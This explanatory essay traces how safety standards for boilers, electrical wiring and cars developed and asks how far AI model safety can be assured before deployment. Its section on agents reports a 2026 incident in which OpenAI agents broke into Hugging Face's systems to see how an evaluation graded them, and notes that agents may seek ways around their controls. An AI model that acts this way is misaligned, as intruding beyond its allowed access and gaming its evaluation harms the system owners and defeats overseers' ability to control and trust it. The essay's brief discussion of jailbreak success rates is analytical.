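# How safety standards for general-purpose technologies develop, and whether safety can be assured before deployment

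## What is a safety standard, and what does it certify?

A safety standard is an agreed, checkable requirement that a product, its maker or its use must meet. Engineering societies, international standards bodies and governments write them to keep risk at a level people will accept. Standards cover, for example, the steel in a boiler, the brakes of a car and the record-keeping of a chemical plant. Most are written by people who know roughly what the product is for and have seen, or can work out, how it might hurt someone.

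Steam power, electricity, computers and artificial intelligence (AI) all have more uses than their makers could have listed in advance, and people began to rely on them before anyone fully understood them. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, gives the high-pressure steam engine as an example in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Engineers of the early nineteenth century soon knew a good deal about thermodynamics and the strength of engine parts, but little about how pressure built up inside a boiler or how corrosion affected it. The safety devices they added did not stop the explosions. Each new technology of this kind raises the question of how much its makers can find out about its dangers before people rely on it.

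### Hazard, harm and risk

The usual definitions come from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, publish together for people who draft standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, so steam under pressure is a hazard even if it never hurts anyone. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether something sets it off, and whether they can get out of the way. A boiler contains the same hazard wherever it is, but it poses a much greater risk under a school than in a remote shed because more people are exposed.

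ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level a society accepts in a given context, based on its current values. So a safe product still carries some risk. Because they think the word "safety" often misleads people, ISO/IEC advise drafters to avoid it where they can and to write "protective helmet", for example, instead of "safety helmet". They also limit "safe" to protection from recognised hazards, so the term does not cover hazards that nobody has thought of.

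Leveson defines safety more simply, as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. By that definition, a boiler that has run for ten years without trouble despite a hidden crack has been safe so far, but by the ISO/IEC definition it may have carried an intolerable risk since the crack appeared. The ISO/IEC guide warns drafters that having few or no recorded incidents does not necessarily mean the risk is low. Any claim about safety made before a product is in use has to be about risk, because no accidents could have happened yet.

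### Reliability and security

Safety and reliability are different properties, though people often treat them as the same. Reliability is the probability that a thing does what its specification says it should, for a given time and under given conditions. Engineers often express it as a failure rate, such as failures per hour of use, or as the mean time between failures. Suppose a type of valve fails on average once in 100,000 hours, and is equally likely to fail in any hour. The chance that one valve runs for a year (8,760 hours) without failing is then e^(−8,760/100,000), or about 92%. Engineers usually get such figures by counting failures, which takes many valves or a long time.

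A reliable system can still be dangerous. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that makes its product without interruption while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. Leveson also cites the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed on arrival at Mars. Its landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, as was normal for those legs. The software engineers had been told to treat such signals as touchdown, so the program shut off the engines while the craft was still descending. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but the designers had missed how the two would interact.

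Making a system more reliable sometimes makes it less safe. A stronger tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and so does more damage. *Safety*, a chapter in a textbook on software products that use machine learning, discusses this example from Leveson and adds a remedy, which is to fit a valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high. With the valve, even a tank with a thinner, less reliable wall can be safer.

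Security differs from both in that it involves an adversary. If rain on a car's camera blurs a stop sign, that is a safety problem, and engineers can estimate how often it rains. If someone puts small stickers on the sign exactly where they make the car's software read it as a speed limit, the rarity of that pattern in nature doesn't protect the car, because the attacker chose the pattern and can use it again. Although the probabilities differ, some remedies work for both safety and security. A mechanical limiter keeps a centrifuge from spinning too fast whether the command comes from an operator's mistake or from malware such as Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges.

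### Three kinds of rule for one boiler

Safety rules can act at different points in a firm's work. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), distinguish rules that fix the technology or steps a firm uses, rules that fix the result it must reach, and rules that fix how it must plan. These can be called design rules, performance rules and process rules. The European Union's pressure equipment law, *Directive 2014/68/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), applies all three to a boiler sold in Europe.

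The design rule settles how thick the wall must be. For ordinary ferritic steel, the general stress in the wall may not exceed two-thirds of the stress at which the steel begins to deform permanently at the design temperature, or five-twelfths of the stress at which it breaks at 20 °C, whichever is smaller. Call that limit S. For a thin cylinder, elementary mechanics then gives the least thickness:

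t = pD / (2Sz)

Here p is the pressure, D the diameter, and z a coefficient for the quality of the welds. The directive allows z = 1 if tests have confirmed that the whole series of welds has no significant defects, 0.85 if the maker has tested welds at random, and 0.7 if someone has only looked at them. For a drum one metre across, at 10 bar and with S at 120 megapascals, the wall must be a little over 4 mm thick when z = 1, about 5 mm when z = 0.85 and about 6 mm when z = 0.7, before any allowance for corrosion. The boiler needs more steel when the maker knows less about the welds. Safety margins in engineering very often compensate for ignorance in this way, but engineers need some prior knowledge of how the thing fails to decide how large the margin should be.

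The performance rule sets the pressure the finished vessel must hold. Under the directive, the maker normally fills the vessel with water and raises the pressure to at least 1.43 times the maximum allowable pressure or 1.25 times the heaviest load expected in service, corrected for temperature, whichever is greater. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) boiler code has a similar test. In the edition that the Wisconsin Legislature excerpts, the pressure rises gradually to at least 1.5 times the maximum working pressure, then falls to that maximum while someone examines the boiler closely.

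Where possible, ISO and IEC prefer requirements that specify performance rather than design. For example, a standard might set a stopping distance for a machine travelling at 20 km/h instead of describing its brakes, which leaves the maker free to find a better brake. But the drafters must be able to identify the performance that matters and measure it. A water test in the factory measures a boiler's strength when it is new and cool, but not after ten years of corrosion.

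The process rule governs how the manufacturer works. The directive requires manufacturers to analyse the hazards and risks that pressure creates in their equipment, and to take that analysis into account when they design and build it. Coglianese and Lazer describe a much fuller version in the chemical industry. After the accident at Bhopal in India killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators looked for new ways to prevent similar chemical releases, and in 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued a rule on highly hazardous chemicals. Firms must identify what could go wrong in each process, rank the processes by factors such as the number of workers at risk and past incidents, and write procedures for normal operation and emergencies. They must certify the procedures every year and audit their compliance every three years.

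Coglianese and Lazer argue that process rules work best where firms differ greatly and regulators struggle to measure the outcome they care about. These rules leave decisions to the people who know most about the plant. But the regulator gives up a clear line between passing and failing, because "good management" is a vague criterion. A firm that complies has shown that it looked for hazards but not that it found them all, which *Safety* says no technique of hazard analysis can guarantee. Still, process rules require the least prior knowledge of the product, which makes them tempting for anything new.

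### Who checks, and when

A requirement has little effect until someone checks whether it is met. *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from NIST, the American government's standards institute, lists who can do the checking: the maker (the "first party"), the buyer (the second), an independent body with no interest in the sale (the third), or the government. Certification, in the strict sense, is a formal statement by an authorised outside body that something meets a stated standard.

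Under *self-certification*, the maker declares that the product complies, and the regulator checks afterwards. The entry for *first-party attestation* (2018) in Electropedia, the international electrotechnical vocabulary, deprecates the term "self-certification" because readers may confuse a maker's word with a certifier's. The term is still used, most visibly in the American car industry, where the manufacturer certifies that each vehicle meets the federal standards and the regulator uses the test procedures in those standards for its own compliance testing (NHTSA, 2020). American boilers are only partly self-certified, because the maker signs a data report for the boiler and a qualified inspector countersigns it.

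*Premarket approval* is stricter, since a regulator must agree before anyone may sell the product. In the United States, the highest-risk medical devices, including those that sustain life, go through it, and FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* describes a scientific review of both safety and effectiveness. In *post-market surveillance*, which begins once the product is on sale, makers or regulators collect reports of harm so they can warn users, repair the product or withdraw it. The FDA can combine the two by approving a device on condition that the maker keeps evaluating it and reporting back. Products can also be inspected after sale, before they cause harm. European rules require makers to build pressure equipment so that inspectors can examine it, with openings into the interior where inspectors need to see inside to make sure it remains safe.

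A certificate, whoever signs it, means only that a particular product or manufacturer met particular requirements on the evidence examined. The requirements cover only what their drafters foresaw. Under the European directive, the essential safety requirements apply only where the hazard exists in conditions that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Those conditions include misuse, but only if it is predictable. ISO/IEC expect drafters to allow for what people, including children, predictably do with a product, even when the instructions forbid it.

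### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a thing meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it does what people need in the place where they will use it. The Mars Polar Lander's software would have passed verification, since it did what the engineers had specified, but it didn't do what the mission needed, and the spacecraft was lost as a result. For a boiler, verification includes measuring the wall against the drawing. Validation includes finding out whether the boiler can handle the local water, the real demand for steam and a tired night shift, and some of that can only be done on site.

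Verification is the easier of the two to finish, because the specification supplies a list to work through. The list is never quite complete, even for boilers. The ASME code, excerpted in the Wisconsin Legislature's *Chapter Comm 41 Appendix*, states that it does not have rules for every detail of design. Where a rule is missing, the manufacturer must propose a design as safe as the rules would have provided and get an inspector to accept it. If nobody can calculate a part's strength with reasonable accuracy, the manufacturer builds and tests a full-sized sample. These gaps are manageable because everyone involved knows what a boiler has to do and what its failure looks like.

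### When nobody can list the uses

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the term "general-purpose technology" its standard meaning in a 1995 paper, with examples such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. Such a technology spreads through much of the economy, keeps improving for a long time, and prompts other people to invent things that depend on it. The important consequence for safety is that its makers cannot list its uses in advance.

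The usual method of writing a safety standard is hard to apply to a general-purpose technology, because its uses can't all be listed in advance. The ISO/IEC procedure starts with the likely users, the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, then identifies the hazards at each stage of the product's life, estimates the risks and reduces those that are too high. Without a list of uses, drafters can't do much of the later work. They can still set requirements for whatever stays the same from one use to the next. A boiler must contain its pressure whether the steam drives a loom or heats a hospital, so boiler-makers can have a good specification without knowing much about looms. A computer is harder to cover this way. An engineer can specify that its power supply must not give anyone a shock, but most of the harm a computer can do depends on programs that other people will write later. And since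 the technology keeps improving, a specification that fitted one generation may not cover what the next can do.

The difficulty is acute for AI. An AI *model* is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data, without a programmer writing out each rule. A *system* is a product built on the model, including its instructions, filters and any tools or machinery it can operate. *Deployment* means putting the system to use, and an *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. One general-purpose model can be part of thousands of systems. According to *Safety*, learned models do not have meaningful functional specifications, and in some cases people cannot say what a correct answer would be. The chapter advises treating the model as an unreliable component and looking for safety in the whole system around it. This is sound engineering for a delivery robot on a pavement, where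 the designers know the surroundings, but it is less helpful to a developer who releases a model without knowing which systems others will build.

*Pre-deployment assurance* is evidence, gathered before a technology is used, that its risk is acceptably low. Experts don't expect it to be complete. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (2026) acknowledges that engineers usually cannot predict every accident in a complex system, but argues that careful hazard analysis can still prevent whole classes of accident. The FDA's guidance for medical devices addresses how much data a maker must provide before approval and how much can wait until patients are using the device. A regulator can strike that balance case by case for a device with one stated purpose. When a technology's purposes are still open, it is much less clear what people can learn about its safety before use and what they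 can learn only through use.

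## Is safety a property of the tool, of its use, or of what people know about it?

How much a maker can learn about a technology's safety before releasing it depends partly on what safety is a property of. If it is a property of the tool, the maker can assess it fully in a laboratory, but if it depends on how people use the tool, much of the evidence doesn't exist until they start using it. Another view is that it makes no sense to call something safe until someone has specified what would count as unsafe. Researchers and engineers have defended each of these views about AI models, and the views are more compatible than they first appear.

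### Safety as a property of the whole system

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* treats safety as an *emergent* property, one that a whole system has but its parts lack. An engineer can measure how reliably a valve in a chemical plant opens and closes, but can't tell from the valve alone whether the plant is safe. Safety also depends on where a tool is used. A gun is equally reliable in a crowded mall and an empty desert, but firing it is safe only in the desert.

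People and rules are parts of the system too. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge, Belgium, with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The port's ramp could not reach the upper car deck at that day's high tide, so the crew had filled ballast tanks to lower the bow. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin, and the officer who should have checked them had gone to the wheelhouse early to keep the ship on schedule. The captain could not see the doors from there and had no indicator light for them. Because the car deck had no dividers, the incoming water ran to one side when the ship turned. Yet a sister ship had once made the crossing safely with its doors open. Leveson concludes that engineers should write down the constraints a system must keep, such as "the doors must be closed before the ship leaves port", and make sure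 that a device, person or rule enforces each one.

Dobbe (2022) applies this view to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. One example is a model that predicts crime for a police force. The developers can adjust the model until it passes a statistical test of fairness. But if officers already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will keep making more arrests there, and those arrests may become training data for the next version, a loop that correcting the model alone cannot break.

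### The phishing email

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) is the best-known statement of this view for today's general-purpose models. Its main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that tricks someone into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. Narayanan and Kapoor ran small tests and found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person.

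A developer might respond by training the model to refuse to write phishing emails. But the email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and that the recipient should click on a link, as many legitimate emails do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. The model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

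Suppose one in every 1,000 requests for such an email comes from a fraudster, and the fraudsters' requests read exactly like everyone else's. A filter that uses only the request must refuse the same share of both groups. If it stops 90% of the fraudulent requests, it also stops 90% of the honest ones, which means refusing 999 honest requests for each fraudulent one. A more capable model would do no better, because the requests don't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

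Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern elsewhere. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about synthetic biology in general, so ensuring that a model never helped one would mean making it refuse all bioengineering questions. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research finding that true but misleading information on social media contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false information did. A model also can't detect whether an essay question is a student's homework.

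They therefore want most defences placed where the attack arrives. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They also think misuse is much easier to catch afterwards than to prevent in the model, because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account and sometimes at the attack itself.

The essay allows some exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model should refuse to produce it, and the reproduction of memorised copyrighted text is a similar case. The essay is mainly about misuse, and it says the argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and other failures. It agrees that it makes sense to study the model when the harm comes from people trusting wrong answers, for instance about an election.

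They had originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person in the picture agreed. They still think it worthwhile for developers to block all nude images. This seems a bigger concession than the exceptions they kept. The model has as little information about consent as it does about the phishing link, yet a blanket refusal is sensible here because it deprives users of much less. Whether to put a safeguard in the model then depends on how well a request separates harmful users from harmless ones, and on how much harm a wrong refusal does. In biology, a developer could refuse only the narrow set of questions that few honest people ask. That would give up certainty but might still reduce the risk, and the essay's argument doesn't rule it out.

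### What belongs to the tool

In the blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, the engineer Jeffrey Snover goes further and argues that only systems can be safe or unsafe, not their components. He thinks it makes no sense to ask whether a hard disk is safe. A system that stores a hospital's patient records on a single disk is unsafe, but the same disk can be part of a safe system if engineers copy the data across several distant sites. Similarly, an AI model that can answer only "hot dog" or "not hot dog" is harmless, however clever it is, but the same model could do harm if it gave diagnoses in a rural emergency room with no doctor checking them.

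The example is fair, but the conclusion is too strong. The international definitions separate a hazard from the risk it poses, which also depends on who is exposed. A toxic solvent is a hazard wherever it is kept, and a manufacturer who replaces it with a harmless one lowers the risk in every factory that buys the product, without visiting any of them. Governments regulate the design of aircraft and medicines for much the same reason, although people can misuse both. So a component can be hazardous wherever it goes, even if the size of the risk depends on where it is used.

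O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, answers Narayanan and Kapoor on practical grounds. Sometimes it makes sense to intervene at the model, and sometimes in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. People have to work out which is best in each case, and O'Keefe thinks blanket statements that rule out either don't help. This changes the question from where safety resides to where people should act. Even if Leveson is right about emergence, changing one part might still be the cheapest way to make the whole system safer. For example, a shipbuilder could have put a door light in the *Herald*'s wheelhouse without knowing about the tides at Zeebrugge.

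Often, changing either the tool or how it is used would help. In 2016 a Tesla driving on its "Autopilot" feature hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Dobbe recounts that American investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a lorry crossing its path, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe concludes that Tesla needed to keep drivers engaged, and also either to make the vision system detect such predictable events or to restrict it to places where its errors could not become dangerous.

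McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, name the two kinds of work. Downstream safety is traditional safety engineering, which examines a product in the setting where people will use it. A humanoid robot, for example, needs different protections in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it has to limit the force it uses on frail people who may move unpredictably. In the factory the people most at risk are probably maintenance workers, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they approach. Upstream safety is the work that developers of general-purpose models do to test a model's capabilities, train it to behave better and add safeguards, mostly without reference to any particular use.

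Car makers have tried something similar for parts. The ISO 26262 standard lets engineers analyse a "safety element out of context", a component whose final use they don't yet know. McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult in practice. An electric motor may drive one wheel or a whole axle, and a car may have one to four such motors, so analysing every arrangement is more work than analysing one actual car. A motor has only a few plausible arrangements, but a language model can be used in more ways than anyone can list.

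McDermid and colleagues suggest that upstream work should supply general knowledge of how models fail, which downstream engineers can turn into questions about their own product. For example, models tend to do worse when conditions differ from their training data. If a self-driving car was trained on French roads, its engineer would ask whether German road signs differ, whether signs that look alike mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can read them. Developing a method for this is still a research problem. The proposal also requires a downstream engineer. When someone uses a general-purpose model directly for their own task, the upstream developer may be the only person who has thought about safety.

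### Can anyone call a thing safe without saying what unsafe means?

David Manheim's online essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* uses a metal rod to approach the problem through verification. The maker may rate the rod to carry a certain load for a certain time within a certain temperature range. Engineers can test each limit, and may accept the rod for one temperature range and reject it for another. A rod that bends too far under its rated load has failed. The maker doesn't know what buyers will do with the rod, but each buyer can compare the rating with the job.

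According to Manheim, language models have no comparable rating. Nobody has stated what they must and must not do, or where people may use them. Testers can look for known kinds of failure, including by "red-teaming" (attacking the model as an opponent would), but there is no agreed standard for the model to meet. Manheim says that until there is one, people should not describe a model as "partly safe" or "good enough for consumer use", and that a model is unsafe if a company releases it without saying what it is safe for.

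Readers objected in the comments. One imagined two identical rods in two identical cars, with a safety standard in force for only one of them. Most people would say the cars were equally safe, though the reader thought it would be foolish to use the rod without a standard. Meeting a standard does not make the rod safe unless the standard is reasonable. Another reader pointed out that people talk sensibly about when a grizzly bear is dangerous, even though there is no standard for grizzly bears.

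The reader who brought up the bears also pointed out that some things are safe, and others unsafe, whether or not anyone knows it. Manheim agreed, and suggested a longer title limited to claims about specific kinds of harm. Manheim explained that the essay was aimed at people who claim a system is safe without any idea of what would make it unsafe. This version of the argument is much easier to accept. A standard doesn't make the rod stronger, but it specifies what someone is claiming when they vouch for it.

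The reply also shows that a safety claim needs less than a full specification. In Leveson's book, failure always means failure to meet some requirement, stated or assumed, so without requirements there can be no failures. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes haven't failed, because nobody designed them to stop the car in that distance. Safety is about losses, and people can name a loss without specifying everything the product should do. The first step in Leveson's method of analysis, as Snover learned it at a workshop, is to define the system, its goals and its losses, which include anything that would seriously upset someone with a stake in it. A developer who cannot list the uses of a language model can still list deaths, stolen money and leaked medical records as losses. The list will be incomplete, but the developer can make meaningful claims about the losses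 on it.

Testing without a standard is more useful than Manheim's essay at first implies. One commenter pointed to outside testers who tried to get GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, to do dangerous things. Their failure was some evidence that others would find it hard too. Another commenter took the result to mean that GPT-4 was unlikely to fail in certain dangerous ways inside any system that wasn't already dangerous without it. This is one of the few kinds of safety evidence that applies across settings, because a model that really lacks an ability will lack it almost everywhere, unless someone retrains it or connects it to tools that supply it. The evidence loses its value as models improve, because testers who find that a model can do something dangerous still don't know how often it will.

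### What follows from having many uses

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues against safety rules for AI models on the grounds that the models are general-purpose. Nobody can ensure that a general-purpose device, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm, and Howard argues that the same is true of AI models that can attempt nearly any problem. The only way to be certain that people won't misuse these models is to prevent direct use and offer a narrow, controlled service instead. Howard would rather regulate what people do with models than how developers build them, and opposes licensing, partly because it would concentrate power. Howard would also secure sensitive places and equipment. For example, if a benchtop DNA printer could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, governments should secure DNA printers, which is a smaller job than controlling every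 computer.

Howard's premise is right, and it follows that no developer can promise that nobody will misuse a general-purpose model. A law requiring that promise would amount to a ban. But the argument doesn't rule out design that makes harm rarer or less severe, as a guard on a kitchen knife makes cuts less frequent.

Safety engineers have had a similar argument before. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend closely on one another, and that people should not build such systems where an accident would be catastrophic. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, answer that Perrow considered only one remedy, adding backups. Engineers can also remove a hazard, for instance by using a harmless material, or simplify the system so that trouble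 in one part doesn't spread. They can even limit the damage from accidents they haven't foreseen, as shipbuilders do by providing lifeboats.

They agree with Perrow that added protection can make a system less safe. In 1966, a piece of zirconium broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. The builders had installed the zirconium as an extra safety feature. Developers therefore need evidence for a claim that a design change reduces risk, just as much as for a claim that the product is safe.

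The size of the reduction matters as well. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and testers then try "jailbreaks", which are prompts meant to get past the refusals. McDermid and colleagues note that jailbreaks succeeded in tens of percent of attempts in some evaluations, while traditional engineering may aim for one dangerous failure in a million operations or fewer. Suppose that a jailbreak works one time in five. Someone who tries once and gives up will fail 80% of the time. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries five times will succeed with probability

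1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

so the safeguard stops most casual misuse but only about a third of these more persistent attackers. A company that suspends accounts after two suspicious attempts would bring the figure down to 36%, provided the attacker can't simply open another account. The refusals belong to the model and the suspensions to the service around it, and each makes the other more useful. Neither does much good once someone has a full copy of the model, because they can make as many attempts as they like, or retrain it until it no longer refuses.

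### Tools that choose their own steps

Computers and pens are passive. Someone who writes a blackmail letter with one chooses the victim, the threat and the words. Howard relies on this passivity when he says that models are only mathematical functions, which "don't do anything themselves" until someone connects them to a system that can act. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, likewise compares AI to electricity and the internet and argues against treating it as a separate, highly autonomous species.

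Developers now sell models as *agents*, systems that take a goal from the user and then choose and carry out many of the steps themselves. The model inside an agent still only calculates numbers, which other software turns into commands. But a user may ask for something innocent, and the agent may take a harmful step that no person chose. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Nobody had misused the agents in Howard's or the 2024 essay's sense of the word.

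The phishing argument also changes for agents, because it depends on the model seeing only the email. An agent that studies the victim, builds the false web page, sends the message and collects the passwords has nearly all the context that the email-writing model lacked, so its developer can reasonably train it to refuse. The argument is weaker for agents but still applies, because a careful criminal could split the work among several of them so that none sees the whole plan.

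Leveson's theory fits agents better than the comparison with a pen does, because it already covers components that make decisions. Leveson says that a controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process it controls, a way to observe it, and a model of its current state. The software of the Mars Polar Lander was such a controller, and it shut off the engines because its model of the situation was wrong. An agent is much closer to this software than to a valve. The business that deploys an agent can decide which files and accounts it may touch and what information it receives. But the developer's training strongly influences how the agent interprets a goal and what it concludes from that information, and the business can't easily change either. Safety still emerges from the whole system, but much more of it now depends on the AI model.

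The same division appeared in reactions to the incidents of 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that AI safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend, while cybersecurity specialists mostly saw companies that had neglected basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan think both groups have a point. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that companies should be liable for what their agents do. But they don't think the control of agents is a solved problem, and they expect it to need steady investment as agents become more capable.

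An agent can also look for ways around the controls placed on it, a problem that a plant designer doesn't have with a valve. Snover's hot-dog classifier avoids this problem because it has only two possible outputs, a limit that works whether or not the model is well-behaved. Few customers would pay for an agent that limited. They want one that can read their files, write programs and use the internet for tasks nobody listed in advance. The more of this a business allows, the more it has to rely on the model to behave well in cases no rule covers.

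## How did boilers, electrical goods and cars get their safety standards?

Boilers, electrical goods and cars all went on sale before there were rules for most of the ways they could hurt people, and the rules usually followed accidents. In the United States the delay was about fifteen years for electric wiring, about seventy for cars and more than a century for factory boilers. The length of the delay depended on how well engineers understood the hazard and on who had to pay for the damage.

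### Boilers

James Watt's steam engines of the late eighteenth century ran at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Watt opposed higher pressures because they increased the risk of explosion. After his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England soon built high-pressure engines, which gave more power at lower cost. Watt campaigned against the new engines and slowed their spread in Britain. He was right about the danger, but he also sold the competing product, and Trevithick complained that Watt's firm was exaggerating the accidents. Leveson tells this story in "High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software", a paper from the early 1990s reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

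Public pressure led engine makers to add two safety devices. A valve released steam when the pressure became dangerous, and a lead plug was supposed to melt if the boiler overheated. Explosions became more frequent anyway. Leveson blames the engineers' ignorance of boilers and their assumption that owners would be careful and operators competent. Most operators had little training, and they could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices. When a boiler exploded, people usually blamed the owner or operator rather than the designer.

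The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, spent six years investigating the causes with the American government's first grant for technological research. Its experiments disproved some engineers' theory that water turned into hydrogen on hot iron and the hydrogen then exploded. They also showed that some of the alloys used in melting plugs changed under heat and pressure, so that a plug might not melt when it should, and they measured how boiler iron lost its strength at high temperatures.

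The first boiler laws in Britain and the United States mostly dealt with what happened after an explosion. They required compensation for the families of passengers killed through neglect, but set no criteria for inspections or qualifications for engineers, and explosions continued. In 1852 Congress passed a law requiring federal inspectors to test steamboat boilers with water under pressure and to license the engineers who ran them. The law didn't apply to locomotives or factories, and steamboat boilers still exploded after it passed. In 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and more than a thousand people died. Leveson slightly overstates the law's effect in crediting it with correcting the problems of steamboat boilers.

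Insurers did much of the checking in factories. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured. It had reason to be strict because it paid for the damage when one exploded. It also saw far more boilers than any factory owner, so it could notice which designs failed and how. But nobody had to buy insurance. In 1905, boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and only 14 in Britain, where the authorities had started to enforce high standards. The United States had about twice as many people, so its death rate was roughly 14 times Britain's.

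Of those 383 people, 58 died in one explosion, at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. According to the New England Historical Society, the factory was running on its old boiler while the newer one was shut down for maintenance. City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) describes how the boiler tore through the building at 7:50 in the morning. The roof and four floors fell on the workers, and many of them then burned to death. ASME's history of its boiler code gives 117 injured, while other accounts give about 150. The explosion almost certainly happened on 20 March, the date given in The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), which the Hartford company published the following month. ASME's history gives 10 March.

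Engineers traced the explosion to a crack in a *lap seam*, where the two edges of a rolled plate overlap and are riveted together. The overlap leaves the boiler slightly out of round, so each rise in pressure pushes the shell towards a true circle and bends the plate beside the seam. After some years the plate may crack. The crack tends to start on the face covered by the overlap, where an inspector can't see it. The remedy was a joint in which the edges meet without overlapping and straps are riveted over both sides.

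Massachusetts set up a board to write boiler rules, and in 1907 it adopted the first state code for building boilers. Ohio followed in 1911, and manufacturers faced the prospect of different rules in every state. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) started work on a common code that year and published it in 1915 as the 1914 edition. The code required a safer type of joint along the length of the shell for boilers more than 36 inches across.

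Unlike the builders of the first high-pressure boilers, engineers by then had measurements of how steam pressure rises with temperature and steel plate of tested strength, so they could calculate the pressure at which a boiler should burst. The 1914 code required that pressure to be at least five times the working pressure. The five-twelfths limit in today's European directive corresponds to a factor of 2.4. Engineers need less spare metal now because they know more about steel and can inspect the inside of a weld. The ASME code had grown to more than 16,000 pages by its 2001 edition, and ASME says 49 of the 50 states have written parts of it into law.

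### Electricity

High-voltage electricity started a similar argument in the 1880s. Thomas Edison warned that high voltage was unreliable and a threat to the public. Like Watt, he was selling the alternative he argued for, in his case a low-voltage system. Elihu Thomson, another inventor, also thought high voltage dangerous but proposed making it safer with protective devices. He argued that this would give a commercial advantage to the companies that were ahead in building them. Leveson considers Thomson's approach more practical, and the electrical industry largely adopted it.

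Britain's strict electrical regulations required more insulation than necessary, and critics blamed them for expensive installations and the country's slow adoption of electricity. Many British engineers replied that the rules prevented fires and injuries, and that America's faster development had come with constant accidents. Both sides could be right, but nobody in the 1890s had good enough figures to judge whether preventing accidents was worth the delay.

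In the United States, fire insurers led the work on electrical safety because they paid when faulty wiring burned down a building. In 1893 they sent William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to examine the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. Merrill opened a testing laboratory in Chicago the next year with the insurers' support, and it became Underwriters Laboratories in 1901. Manufacturers sent product samples to the laboratory, which tested them against the standard for that kind of product and allowed those that passed to carry its label. The label was voluntary, but it became very important once insurers and city inspectors began to look for it. Insurers, electrical firms and others also agreed on a National Electrical Code in 1897, only fifteen years after Edison opened his first power station in New York.

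Wiring was a good subject for a standard because its main hazard is the same whatever people do with the electricity. A current I in a wire of resistance R produces heat at the rate

P = I²R

so doubling the current quadruples the heat. A fuse melts and breaks the circuit when the current goes above a set limit. An electrician chooses the fuse to suit the wire in the wall and doesn't need to know what people will plug in. If someone connects a machine that nobody had invented when the house was built, the fuse still cuts the current before the wire gets hot enough to start a fire. People can defeat it, though, just as boiler operators defeated safety valves. American householders used to put a penny in place of a blown fuse. Manufacturers later made fuses that fit only a holder of the matching rating, which prevents people from fitting one that is too large.

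Underwriters Laboratories (UL) certifies products such as lamp cords, switches and toasters, and has never certified electricity itself. When somebody invents a new kind of appliance, UL's engineers have to work out how it can hurt people. The standards cover what passes through the socket and the dangers of each familiar appliance, but not everything that people do with electricity. For example, a label on a radio is evidence that the radio won't start a fire, but the certification doesn't cover what a government might broadcast.

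### Cars and the second collision

The first important safety rule for American cars came from a court. Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer, and a wheel made of defective wood collapsed and threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, and argued that it owed a duty of care only to the dealer it had sold the car to. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court disagreed, ruling that a manufacturer must take care with any product that would endanger people if carelessly made, even if the injured person bought it from someone else.

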